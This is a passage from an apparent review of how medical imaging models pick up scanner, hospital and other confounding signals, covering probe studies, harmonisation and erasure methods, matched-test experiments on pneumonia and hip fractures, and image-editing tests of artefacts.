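| SwiFT | Logistic regression | 88.6% | 31.1% | 70.2% | 60.1% |
| SwiFT | Support vector machine | 85.1% | 52.2% | 68.4% | 65.8% |

After ComBat, a flexible probe on BrainLM's features still classified the site correctly, out of nine, 64% of the time, although a linear probe alone would have suggested that most of the site information was gone. ComBat worked better on a hand-engineered alternative, the correlations in activity between pairs of brain regions, where the same flexible probe was correct only 35% of the time.

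After ComBat, diagnosis accuracy barely changed for BrainLM but fell ten percentage points for the linear probe on SwiFT, though Tao and colleagues describe the results as essentially unchanged. Either ComBat removed some real signs of ADHD or part of the original accuracy came from site information in the features, and we can't tell which from the table. Tao and colleagues suggest that controlling site effects during pretraining or fine-tuning may work better than correcting the features afterwards.

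The probes also detected differences subtler than a change of machine. One site in Beijing had supplied three batches of scans from identical scanners with identical settings, yet the third batch formed the most distinct group in the features. Nobody could have predicted this from a record of scanner models.

Travelling volunteers provide a stricter test of such corrections, because harmonisation should make scans of one person on two machines agree as closely as two scans on one machine. The ON-Harmony team tested this with a measure of how strongly water diffuses along nerve tracts. They reported in *Proceedings for the Inaugural Meeting of the International Society for Tractography* (2026) that harmonisation reduced the differences between scanners, but that these remained larger than the differences between repeat scans on one scanner.

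### Why erasing the dataset did not help

Other methods try to delete the dataset information altogether. Luu and Tuchinov tested four on their eight sets of features:

- INLP trains a linear classifier to name the dataset, deletes the directions it uses and repeats.
- LEACE calculates in one step which directions to delete, while changing the features as little as possible.
- CORAL rescales each dataset so that its averages, and the correlations between its features, match those of the training pool.
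- Adversarial training alters the features until a second network can't name the dataset.

LEACE and CORAL worked as designed, but none of the 32 combinations of method and features significantly improved sequence recognition on unseen datasets, and seven made it significantly worse. For the seven networks, LEACE cut the score for identifying the dataset from 0.84–0.95 to 0.03–0.26, though it barely worked on the 26 hand-engineered features, which still scored 0.84.

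Within the training datasets, using LEACE to remove dataset information also removed some sequence information. It lowered the networks' sequence scores by 0.14 to 0.24, while removing the same number of random directions lowered them by only 0.01 to 0.05. Luu and Tuchinov attribute this to the inconsistent directions. If each dataset separates T1 from FLAIR in its own way, those differences help distinguish the datasets, so removing dataset information also removes sequence information. CORAL fails for a related reason, because matching averages and correlations does not correct the direction that separates T1 from FLAIR in the new dataset.

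The makeup of the collection probably contributed too. Six of the 17 datasets contain only T1 scans and one contains only FLAIR. These datasets differ partly by sequence, so erasing the differences between them would remove sequence information even if every dataset used the same directions. Similarly, if a hospital scans mostly very ill patients on one machine, erasing the differences between machines would remove information about diagnosis.

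Rahbar found earlier that neither INLP nor ComBat gave a significant gain at unseen sites, and suggested that the features held too little clinical information to begin with. That explanation can't apply to Luu and Tuchinov's study, where the features clearly held information about the sequence. Rahbar also found that removing the site directions made the network worse at outlining brain structures.

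Corrections can work when the problem is a shift. For recognising sex on unseen datasets, CORAL raised the score of the 26 hand-engineered features from 0.51 to 0.65, and subtracting each dataset's average raised it to 0.61. Luu and Tuchinov also cite FEATMAP, a 2026 method that successfully corrected foundation model features using paired scans of the same people. Unlike dataset labels, these pairs show directly what the scanner changes, because the patient stays the same, but public collections rarely contain them.

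### Hospital signatures in mammograms and tissue slides

Features can contain plenty of information about their source and still work well elsewhere. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 frozen encoders on 15 mammography datasets. For five of the encoders, it plotted the features of an American and a Vietnamese dataset together using UMAP, which compresses many features into a two-dimensional map. The datasets remained visibly separate for all five, including MaMA, which had the highest average AUC for cancer on outside datasets (0.718).

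The maps are weaker evidence than a probe because they provide no score and UMAP can exaggerate or hide gaps. The two groups of women also differed. Nguyen and colleagues counted dense breasts in 90% of the Vietnamese images and 45% of the American ones. Density is a real property of the breast that raises the risk of cancer, so an encoder that did not capture it would perform worse. Some of the separation on the maps may therefore come from differences between the women rather than between the machines.

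Pathology slides carry strong signatures of the hospital they come from, partly because laboratories stain tissue differently. According to Luu and Tuchinov's summary, Edwin de Jong and colleagues tested ten pathology foundation models in 2025 and found that all of them strongly encoded the medical centre. PathoROB, a benchmark from Jonah Kömen and colleagues, extended this to 20 models and 34 centres. An earlier study by Kömen's group found that processing the images did not remove the signatures.

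PathoROB compares how many of a slide's nearest neighbours in feature space share its hospital with how many share its biology. Luu and Tuchinov made the same comparison on brain scans. For BrainFM, 88% of a scan's ten nearest neighbours came from the same dataset and 77% had the same sequence. 3DINO was the only model for which the sequence matched at least as often as the dataset (89% against 87%). The probe's score for naming the dataset was almost identical for the two models. Comparing neighbours is more informative because it measures the strength of the unwanted information relative to the useful kind.

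### Recoverable information and used information

If a probe can identify the scanner from image features, the features contain information about the scanner, but a diagnosis based on them doesn't necessarily depend on that information. A simple classifier computes its score as a weighted sum, z = w · h, where h is the list of features and w is the list of weights. If moving a patient to another scanner changes the features by d, the score changes by w · d, which may be large or exactly zero.

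Suppose one feature measures the tumour and another is 0 on scanner A and 5 on scanner B. A probe can identify the scanner every time. If the diagnostic classifier gives the features weights of 1 and 0, moving a patient from A to B doesn't change the score. With weights of 1 and 0.4, the move adds 2 to the score and multiplies the predicted odds of cancer by about 7.4. The probe's result is the same in both cases because it doesn't use the diagnostic weights.

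A phantom study can show that a texture feature changes between scanners, in which case a model that includes it may become less accurate on the new machine. But a phantom has no diagnosis, so the study can't show whether the feature would also become a shortcut. Studies of travelling volunteers can get closer to an answer if researchers run the finished model on both scans of the same person and compare the predictions, which measures w · d directly. If the volunteers are healthy, though, their scans cover only one end of the range of scores.

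A probe's failure to find scanner information doesn't prove that the features are safe either. After ComBat, a linear probe on BrainLM missed site information that a more flexible probe found, and a diagnostic network with many layers is even more flexible.

To show that a classifier uses site information, we have to examine its diagnostic predictions. Tao and colleagues built a deliberately bad dataset, with healthy people from one site and ADHD patients from another. A classifier on SwiFT's features separated the two groups with 100% accuracy, but the same features gave only 77% and 72% within the individual sites. The extra accuracy almost certainly came from the site, since the features also separated the sites with 100% accuracy when everyone was healthy. De Jong and colleagues examined errors in pathology, using data that had not been arranged to mislead the models. When the classifiers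 were wrong, they tended to confuse a slide with others from the same medical centre, which would be hard to explain if they had not used information about where the slides came from.

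## Hospital studies of networks that relied on scanner and site

Two research groups directly tested whether diagnostic networks use information about the hospital or scanner an image came from, one with chest X-rays and the other with hip X-rays. Both trained a network to detect a disease and then varied which patients they tested it on. A network that relies on this information should score lower when the diseased and healthy test patients come from the same mix of hospitals and scanners.

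### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They fine-tuned a standard network, DenseNet-121, on images from the National Institutes of Health, from Mount Sinai in New York, or from both. For the pneumonia task, they reserved all the images from the third system, Indiana University's, for external testing.

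Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of images had the label, than at NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differed. At Mount Sinai, the labelling software counted a case as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

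The table gives the AUC of each network on each test set. The last row is for a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient without using the image.

| Training images | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |
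| None (hospital only) | 0.861 | 0.500 | 0.500 | – |

The network trained on data from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but at each hospital separately it did about as well as a network trained only there. Its high pooled score therefore came mostly from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. That ranking did not help at Indiana, where the AUC was 0.815 (p = 0.001 for the difference).

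The drop shows that the pooled score was inflated, but not that pooling made the network worse. The pooled network had the highest AUC of the three at Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885, and the ranking is uncertain.

The inflation is clearer in the false alarms. Zech and colleagues set a separate threshold for each test set so that the network would catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases. The pooled network's specificity was 70.6% on the pooled test set, but 45.1% at Mount Sinai, 23.4% at NIH and 23.0% at Indiana. At Indiana, the network therefore flagged 77% of patients who didn't have pneumonia.

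A high pooled score doesn't by itself prove that a network has learned to recognise the hospital. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned that NIH patients have less pneumonia, yet its AUC on the pooled test set was 0.862, well above its AUC at either hospital. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker in general. For example, 46% of their images had a label for fluid around the lungs, compared with 12% at NIH. A network that responds to real signs of illness would also tend to rank Mount Sinai's images higher.

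### Changing only the link between hospital and disease

To separate these explanations, Zech and colleagues built five cohorts of 20,000 patients, with 10,000 from each hospital. Every cohort had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, with the same rate in men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. The researchers trained a new network on each cohort, then tested it on other patients with the same split and on patients from Indiana. The third column below shows the results of applying the formula from the two-hospital example to each split.

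| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, hospital only | AUC, network, internal | AUC, network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the internal and external scores were almost the same. Making the rates unequal raised the internal score, whichever hospital had the higher rate. The last two rows are the stronger evidence because in them the hospital with generally healthier patients had more pneumonia. A network that responded only to signs of illness should have done worse on these cohorts, if anything. The most likely explanation for the rise is that the networks learned which hospital's images carried the higher risk.

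The evidence that this harmed the networks at a new hospital is weaker. Their scores at Indiana fell as the imbalance grew, but all five scores come from the same 39 cases. The interval for the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819) overlaps the one for the worst network (0.552 to 0.730).

A network trained to recognise which hospital system an image came from was correct for 99.95% of NIH test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the image to show left or right. Zech and colleagues also divided the network's final feature maps into 49 squares and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. This probably overstates how much of the image reveals its source, because in a network this deep each square also carries information from the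 surrounding image, possibly including the marker.

Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove such traces. Another network correctly sorted all 6,254 portable test images from Mount Sinai by department, either inpatient wards or emergency. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images afterwards. Department would have been a nearly useless shortcut for predicting pneumonia, however. Pneumonia was somewhat more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), but more than nine in ten of these patients were on the wards, so ranking by department alone would give an AUC of only about 0.51.

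### Hip fractures and matched test sets

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, studied what a fracture model might be using besides the fracture itself, within a single hospital system. They had 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. Each image came with five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

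The researchers trained a separate model to predict each of these variables from the image, and all of the models beat chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner's model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for priority and 0.78 for fracture. The researchers reduced every variable to two values, so the 1.00 covers only the two most common scanners. A model that predicted fracture using only information about how the hospital handled the case reached 0.89, higher than the 0.78 from the image.

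To find out whether the fracture model was using these variables, Badgeley and colleagues built matched test sets:

1. They took all 207 test images labelled as showing a fracture.
2. They measured how much each of these patients differed from every patient without a fracture, using Gower's distance. Each variable contributes a number from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible), and the distance is the average. Suppose ages in the data span 80 years. Two women aged 80 and 72, scanned on different machines, differ by 0.1 in age, 0 in sex and 1 in scanner, so their distance is 1.1/3, or about 0.37.
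3. For each fracture they picked the closest available image without one, never using an image twice.
4. They ran the finished model on the new test set without retraining it.

In a perfectly matched set, patients with and without fractures have the same ages, history of falls and scanners. A model that uses only those variables will score about 0.5, while one that detects the fracture can still tell the groups apart.

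| Test set | Images | Patients | Scanners | Mean age | Fracture AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 5,970 | 2,256 | 11 | 61 | 0.78 |
| Fractures and random controls | 416 | 275 | 10 | 67 | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 252 | 9 | 75 | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 416 | 217 | 8 | 75 | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 411 | 186 | 6 | 74 | 0.52 |

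With full matching, the model did no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). The random controls rule out the smaller test set as the cause. It's harder to separate the effects of patient and hospital variables, because matching on pain and falls also happened to equalise the fracture rates on the two most common scanners. Part of the drop to 0.67 may therefore be due to the scanner.

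The model was also unusually likely to fail this test. To compare many models quickly, Badgeley and colleagues used a frozen encoder pretrained on everyday photographs. They compressed its 2,048 features into the ten combinations that varied most between images, then fitted a logistic regression to these. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten. A thin fracture line changes very little of an image shrunk to 299 × 299 pixels, so much of the information about fractures may have been lost before training began. The study is good evidence that a respectable AUC can come almost entirely from confounders. It is much weaker evidence about networks trained end to end, since logistic regression on ten fixed numbers is closer to the radiomics pipeline than to such networks.

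### Counting the same evidence twice

In the two-hospital example, the model's score already reflected the local disease rate, so a doctor who knew that rate could count it twice. The same can happen with a patient's age or a recent fall, because the score may reflect these indirectly, perhaps through the scanner used for urgent cases.

Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a doctor with *naive Bayes*, a method that combines evidence as if each piece were independent. Combining the image score with the patient variables gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together (p = 0.01). Adding the hospital variables raised these figures to 0.90 and 0.91. The loss was small, and the image score was still useful, since the patient variables alone gave 0.79. But AUC depends only on how the patients are ranked, so it doesn't measure how much double counting inflates the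 probabilities. No doctors took part, and real ones may combine evidence better or worse than the formula does.

### A fracture network that passed the matched test

Badgeley and colleagues applied the same matching procedure to a hip fracture network that William Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide. The network's AUC was 0.99 with both random controls and full matching. They had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less strict, but a network that relied heavily on the matched variables would be very unlikely to score 0.99 after matching.

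The two projects differed in many ways. Gale's group had about twice as many training images, a fracture rate of 12% and partly manual labels. All their patients came from emergency departments, so the hospital variables were less strongly associated with fracture. The group used one network to find the hip and crop the image around it, and a second to examine the crop at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Cropping removes markers at the edge of the image, and the higher resolution preserves fine fracture lines. Nobody varied these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

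A network that passes a matched test may still work less well for some patients. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) divided the fractures in the Adelaide data by type. The network found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of those labelled cervical, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. Subtle fractures are hard to see, and both types were uncommon in the data, so these errors probably have nothing to do with the scanner.

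### Ink on the skin

The ink that surgeons draw around suspicious moles, mentioned earlier, is a shortcut that is obvious once someone looks for it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a test of how this ink affected a melanoma network approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas under magnification, first without ink and then with it. They also cropped the images to remove the markings.

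| Images | Melanomas found | False alarms among 107 benign moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 of 23 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 of 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The moles were the same in all three sets, so differences between patients can't explain the extra false alarms. This makes the test stronger evidence of cause than either X-ray study. The researchers suspect that ink was more common around melanomas in the network's more than 120,000 training images, but the test doesn't show how the network came to associate ink with melanoma.

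The AUC fell only slightly while false alarms more than tripled. Ink raised the scores of benign and malignant moles alike, which left their order mostly intact but pushed many benign moles over the threshold. In a routine collection, where doctors mark mainly the moles that worry them, ink could even raise the AUC.

Cropping the images led to fewer false alarms than leaving the skin unmarked. Something else around the moles may also have caused false alarms, or the closer view may have helped the network.

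### Chest drains and subgroup testing

In a *pneumothorax*, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed, so a network is most useful for undiagnosed patients.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays that Zech's group had also used. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition. Luke Oakden-Rayner then labelled which test images showed a drain. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall figure mostly reflected performance on treated patients, because 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain.

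The radiologist found this subgroup by *error auditing*, looking through a model's mistakes for a pattern. This method depends on what the reviewer notices and can easily miss rare subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe two other methods. In *schema completion*, experts list the important subgroups in advance and label the test images accordingly, as with the fracture types in Adelaide. This takes a lot of work and misses any subgroup the experts didn't think of.

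The remaining method uses software to group the images by their learned features and then compares error rates between the groups. It worked well for pneumothorax, where drains appeared in 84% of the low-error group but only 17% of the high-error group. It failed on a collection of bone X-rays, where a network had an AUC of 0.91 for abnormalities in general but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Joint disease made up 12% of the high-error group and 8% of the low-error group, a difference few reviewers would have noticed.

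A gap between subgroups doesn't prove that the network uses the cue that defines them. The original labels for the bone X-rays had caught only 60% of the joint disease, and the signs of that disease are subtle, which is enough to explain the low score. Similarly, a pneumothorax without a drain may be smaller and harder to see. It would be more informative to compare the network's scores on images without a pneumothorax. If the scores are higher when a drain is present, the network is responding to the drain or to something that accompanies it.

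The weakness isn't universal either. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), Seah, Tang and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner, tested a commercial network on subgroups such as patients with and without drains. Its AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981 overall, and no subgroup fell below that by more than 0.05, the margin the team had defined as clinically significant.

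### Drains and scanners in the foundation model MedCLIP

Foundation models have not eliminated these problems, although the evidence is less clear than for the older network. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied MedCLIP, a model pretrained on chest X-rays and medical text. They froze its image network and trained probes at 17 depths to recognise disease.

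For pneumothorax in the NIH images, the final probe had an AUC of 0.840 in images with drains and 0.812 in images without. The gap is much smaller than the 0.17 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found, but the two aren't directly comparable because Pedersen and colleagues also divided the images without pneumothorax by drain. Every image in a group has the same drain status, so detecting the drain can't raise a network's AUC. An AUC calculated this way mainly reflects how hard the cases in each group are.

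The drain labels were also doubtful. Non-experts had labelled the pneumothorax cases, and another network had labelled the rest. That network labelled 46% of the test images without pneumothorax as having drains, which seems high. Three of five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected had a visible drain but were labelled "no drain".

They put more weight on how the probes' confidence changed with depth. In the NIH images, confidence stayed low until the 13th of the encoder's 16 blocks and then rose most for pneumothorax cases. Among images without pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain. This resembles what Boland and colleagues found for small artificial squares, which mainly affected the later layers. But a real pneumothorax is also a local finding that a network might detect only in later layers, so the curves can't show that the drain was responsible.

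The paper's results for PadChest, a Spanish collection, contain a stronger hint of a scanner shortcut. The images came from two makes of machine, Philips and Imaging Dynamics Company (IDC):

| Pneumothorax test images | Cases | Images without pneumothorax | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips | 78 | 10,722 | 0.801 |
| IDC | 4 | 10,966 | 0.852 |
| Both | 82 | 21,688 | 0.875 |

The combined AUC is higher than the AUC for either machine, as in the pneumonia study. Ranking every Philips image above every IDC image would by itself give an AUC of 0.73. To reach 0.875 overall, the probe must have ranked the typical Philips image with pneumothorax above roughly 95% of the IDC images without it, compared with 80% of the Philips images without it. The probe may have detected which machine was used, or an "R" marker that appears in the IDC images. But if the hospital used the Philips machine for sicker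 patients, real signs of illness could have had the same effect. The AUC for IDC alone means very little because it is based on only four cases.

### Two machines of the same model

Zech's group created a link between machine and disease by choosing which real patients to train on. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) did the same with photoacoustic images in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. Photoacoustic imaging is a newer technique in which short laser pulses make tissue give off ultrasound, which the machine turns into a picture of the blood in the tissue. Bender and Knopp's group had calf images from 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the limbs.

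The images came from two machines of the same model. One had broken sensors and a ring-shaped noise pattern, and the other had sensors that responded slightly too early. The researchers corrected these faults in five steps, which removed most of the visible differences, but a network could still tell the machines apart with an AUC of 1.0. From a patch of tissue 3 mm across, the network reached an AUC of 0.98 with six wavelengths of light and 0.74 with one.

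They then trained disease networks on sets of 96 people, always with 48 patients and 48 healthy volunteers, and with 48 people on each machine. They changed only how many of the patients came from each machine:

- With 24 patients on each, the network did about equally well on both machines.
- With 30 on one and 18 on the other, a bias was already visible.
- With 36 and 12, the network did well only on test sets with the same imbalance or a stronger one. Its AUC fell steadily as the imbalance in the test set shrank and then reversed.
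- With all 48 on one machine, its predictions depended entirely on the machine.

The disease was hard to detect, with an AUC of about 0.77, while the machine was trivially easy to identify, which probably made the network more likely to learn the shortcut. Balancing the training set removed the bias, but Bender and colleagues still found information about the machine in the early and middle layers of the network trained on the balanced set, although its final prediction barely used that information.

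The test set had only 64 people. The two machines were also different versions of the model, one with European certification and one without, so identical machines might be harder to tell apart. Still, the result suggests that images from a hospital's two machines of the same model may not be safe to pool.

The same laboratory had earlier found a similar effect with patients' sex. Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, used calf images from 147 people. One network predicted a person's sex with an AUC of 0.75, almost as well as another detected the disease (0.79). When all the patients in the training set were men and all the healthy people were women, the disease network's AUC was 0.21 lower on a balanced test set than on one with the same split. Networks trained with a higher proportion of men among the patients tended to miss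 disease in women more often.

Only 40 people were available for testing, so these figures are rough. The interval for predicting sex, for example, runs from 0.52 to 0.94. Unlike a scanner trace, sex affects the risk of this disease and how it appears. But a doctor already knows the patient's sex and could count it twice when using a score that partly reflects it, as in the hip study.

### Limits of matched and subgroup tests

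Matching changes which patients a test covers. In the hip study, the fully matched set kept 7% of the test images, and the mean age rose from 61 to 74. The final AUC of 0.52 therefore applies to patients whose age, symptoms and treatment resembled those of someone with a fracture. Such patients may have worn joints or old injuries that make a fracture harder to recognise, which could lower the AUC even of a network that used no shortcut. Age alone is an unlikely explanation, since matching on age and sex barely changed the result. Having radiologists read both the random and the matched sets would help test this explanation, because their accuracy would also fall if the matched patients' images were harder to read.

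Matching also needs many patients to choose from. Badgeley and colleagues started with almost 6,000 test images and ended with 186 patients. A hospital with 70 test patients, about the median in the radiomics comparisons, would often find no close match for a patient scanned on a rarely used machine.

Both methods depend on what the hospital recorded. Badgeley and colleagues had to fill in missing values for body mass index and several hospital variables. A model could also use a cue that nobody had recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes more generally that the failures that matter to patients don't always correspond to the information developers have. An image property such as unusual blur may never appear in the hospital's records, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that subgroup tests based on those records will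 miss it.

Grouping images by their learned features avoids the need for records, but the same paper notes that training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation, so images with a technical flaw may not form their own group. The probe studies suggest that plenty of scanner information survives training anyway. Even when the software finds a group with many errors, someone has to look at the images and work out what they have in common.

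## Experiments that plant, remove or edit image artefacts

A matched test compares two groups of patients, so some difference between the groups may always explain part of the result. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the patient and changing the image, as the dermatology researchers did when they photographed the same moles with and without ink. If s(x) is a network's score for an image x, and x′ is the same image after one change, then

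effect of the change = average of s(x′) − s(x)

If researchers alter only the noise and the scores move, the network responds to noise.

Editing images after a network has been trained tests what information that network uses, while training a new network on edited images tests what information the images contain. If a network trained on X-rays with the lungs removed can still "diagnose" pneumonia, the images must contain a shortcut, but a network trained on whole X-rays may not have used it.

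### Chest X-rays without the lungs

Early in the pandemic, most studies of COVID-19 detection took all their COVID-19 images from one online repository and the other images from older collections. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested how much a network could learn from this difference in sources alone. They combined 144 images from the repository with three older collections: the NIH X-rays, Stanford's CheXpert and a set of children's X-rays. They shrank each image to 360 pixels on its shorter side, then painted a black square up to 300 pixels wide over the centre, which hid most of the lungs and left a border as narrow as 30 pixels.

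AlexNet, a standard network, then learned to identify which collection each image came from. The AUC was between 0.92 and 0.999 for every pair of collections. Cropping the images to similar proportions and evening out their contrast barely made the collections harder to tell apart, since the lowest AUC was still 0.92. The repository was the hardest collection to recognise. With the largest square, the network correctly identified 88 of the repository's 144 images and wrongly assigned about 3% of the NIH images to the repository.

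When every COVID-19 image comes from one repository, a network can identify COVID-19 images by recognising the repository. It can therefore reach an AUC above 0.9 even when the lungs are hidden. Maguolo and Nanni did not test any published networks, so they could not determine which ones relied on the repository. They recommended reporting the score obtained without the lungs next to every result, to show how much of the result depended on the lungs.

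In a stricter test, the researchers trained networks to separate COVID-19 images from two of the older collections, then tested them on the third. The AUC was 0.68 when the third collection was NIH, 0.62 for CheXpert, and 0.36 to 0.42 for the children's X-rays. The networks labelled nearly every image as COVID-19. The COVID-19 images came from doctors around the world, so they had little in common. The networks had probably learned to recognise the two older collections used in training and to label everything else as COVID-19.

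The opposite experiment keeps the lungs and deletes the rest. Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and Moro-Velázquez (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images*, trained a network on more than 79,500 X-rays, over 8,500 of them showing COVID-19, and prepared the images in three ways. The network scored worst when software had removed everything outside the lungs, with an average recall of 87.4% across healthy people, pneumonia and COVID-19. It may have lost markers and borders that helped it in the other versions, but the software may also have removed diseased lung that it failed to recognise as lung. The remaining pixels still carry each collection's noise and contrast, so shortcuts may have contributed even to the 87.4%.

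### A texture signature that measured tumour volume

Removal tests also work on hand-engineered features, and one overturned the best-known result in radiomics. In 2014 Hugo Aerts and colleagues reduced 440 features to a signature of four that predicted cancer patients' survival. They fitted it to 422 patients with lung cancer and confirmed it in three other groups, two with head and neck cancer. Later studies confirmed it in three more groups. This consistency across scanners and hospitals seemed to show that texture on a CT scan reveals something general about tumours.

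In *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development*, Welch, McIntosh, Aerts and colleagues (2019) refitted a radiomic signature and then shuffled the voxels at random, which destroyed all texture. They kept the tumour outlines, so size and shape were preserved. They measured performance with the concordance index, the probability that the patient with the higher predicted risk dies first, where 0.5 is chance. In head and neck cancer, the signature scored 0.64 on both the real and the shuffled scans, the same as tumour volume alone.

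The result follows from the features' formulas. One of the four features, energy, is the sum of the squared intensities of every voxel in the tumour, so a tumour with twice as many voxels has about twice the energy. Grey-level non-uniformity also grows with tumour size, although its name suggests that it measures only texture. Its usual formula squares the number of runs in each grey-level bin, adds the squares and divides by the total number of runs. With 1,000 runs spread evenly over ten bins, the value is 10 × 100² / 1,000 = 100. For a tumour with the same texture and twice as many runs, it is 10 × 200² / 2,000 = 200.

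Putz and Fietkau (2021) report in *Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics*, a German commentary on the study, that grey-level non-uniformity had a rank correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with volume. The third feature, a filtered version of grey-level non-uniformity, also correlated with volume at 0.99. Only compactness, a measure of shape, was largely independent of volume (−0.38), and it added some information about survival.

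Aerts's group had chosen features that were stable between repeat scans and predicted survival. Volume meets both criteria, so the selection favoured features that correlated with it. Stability was also associated with volume in the rectal cancer scans described earlier.

Putz and Fietkau also defend the original work on some points. Aerts and colleagues had compared their signature with volume, and adding the signature to volume raised the index slightly in all three groups (from 0.63 to 0.65, 0.68 to 0.69, and 0.65 to 0.68). Welch's team used different software and a different head and neck group. The signature may therefore contain slightly more information than volume, but its texture features clearly didn't contribute the texture information their name implied.

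Tumour volume, unlike scanner noise, is a real property of the patient, and large tumours are dangerous at every hospital. External validation never exposed the problem because the signature did work elsewhere, though not for the stated reason. A doctor could have made the same prediction from volume alone. A good external score doesn't show what a model measures, whether the model is a network or a formula.

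Radiomic features commonly depend on tumour size. According to *Enhancing the stability of CT radiomics across different volume of interest sizes*, Lu and colleagues had to drop 473 of 1,160 features in kidney cancer because tumour size affected them. In *Uncontrolled Confounders May Lead to False or Overvalued Radiomics Signature*, however, a kidney cancer signature made independent of both tumour size and slice thickness still divided patients into two groups that differed in stage and survival.

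### Answering questions without the X-ray

Some newer *multimodal models* pair a language model with an image encoder to answer written questions about a scan. They can use the question itself as a shortcut, since some findings are common enough that "yes" is usually right.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to eight systems with downloadable weights. Two systems received only the question text, and a third, RAD-DINO, received only the image and was used as a frozen encoder with a logistic regression for each finding. The team kept each question fixed and swapped the X-ray for another patient's. The correct answer stayed the same in one swap and reversed in the other, so a perfect reader would change none of its correct answers after the first swap and all of them after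 the second.

| System | Input | Accuracy | Correct answers changed, same-answer swap | Correct answers changed, opposite-answer swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | Image | 72.2%* | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Both | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Both | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Both | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Question | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
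| LLaVA-Med-7B | Both | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Both | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |

*On the 1,852 questions about whether a finding is present.

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to everything. Mistral's answers changed with the image, but about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed. Both scored below MedGemma-27B-text, which was given no image, and below the 52.0% from always answering "no".

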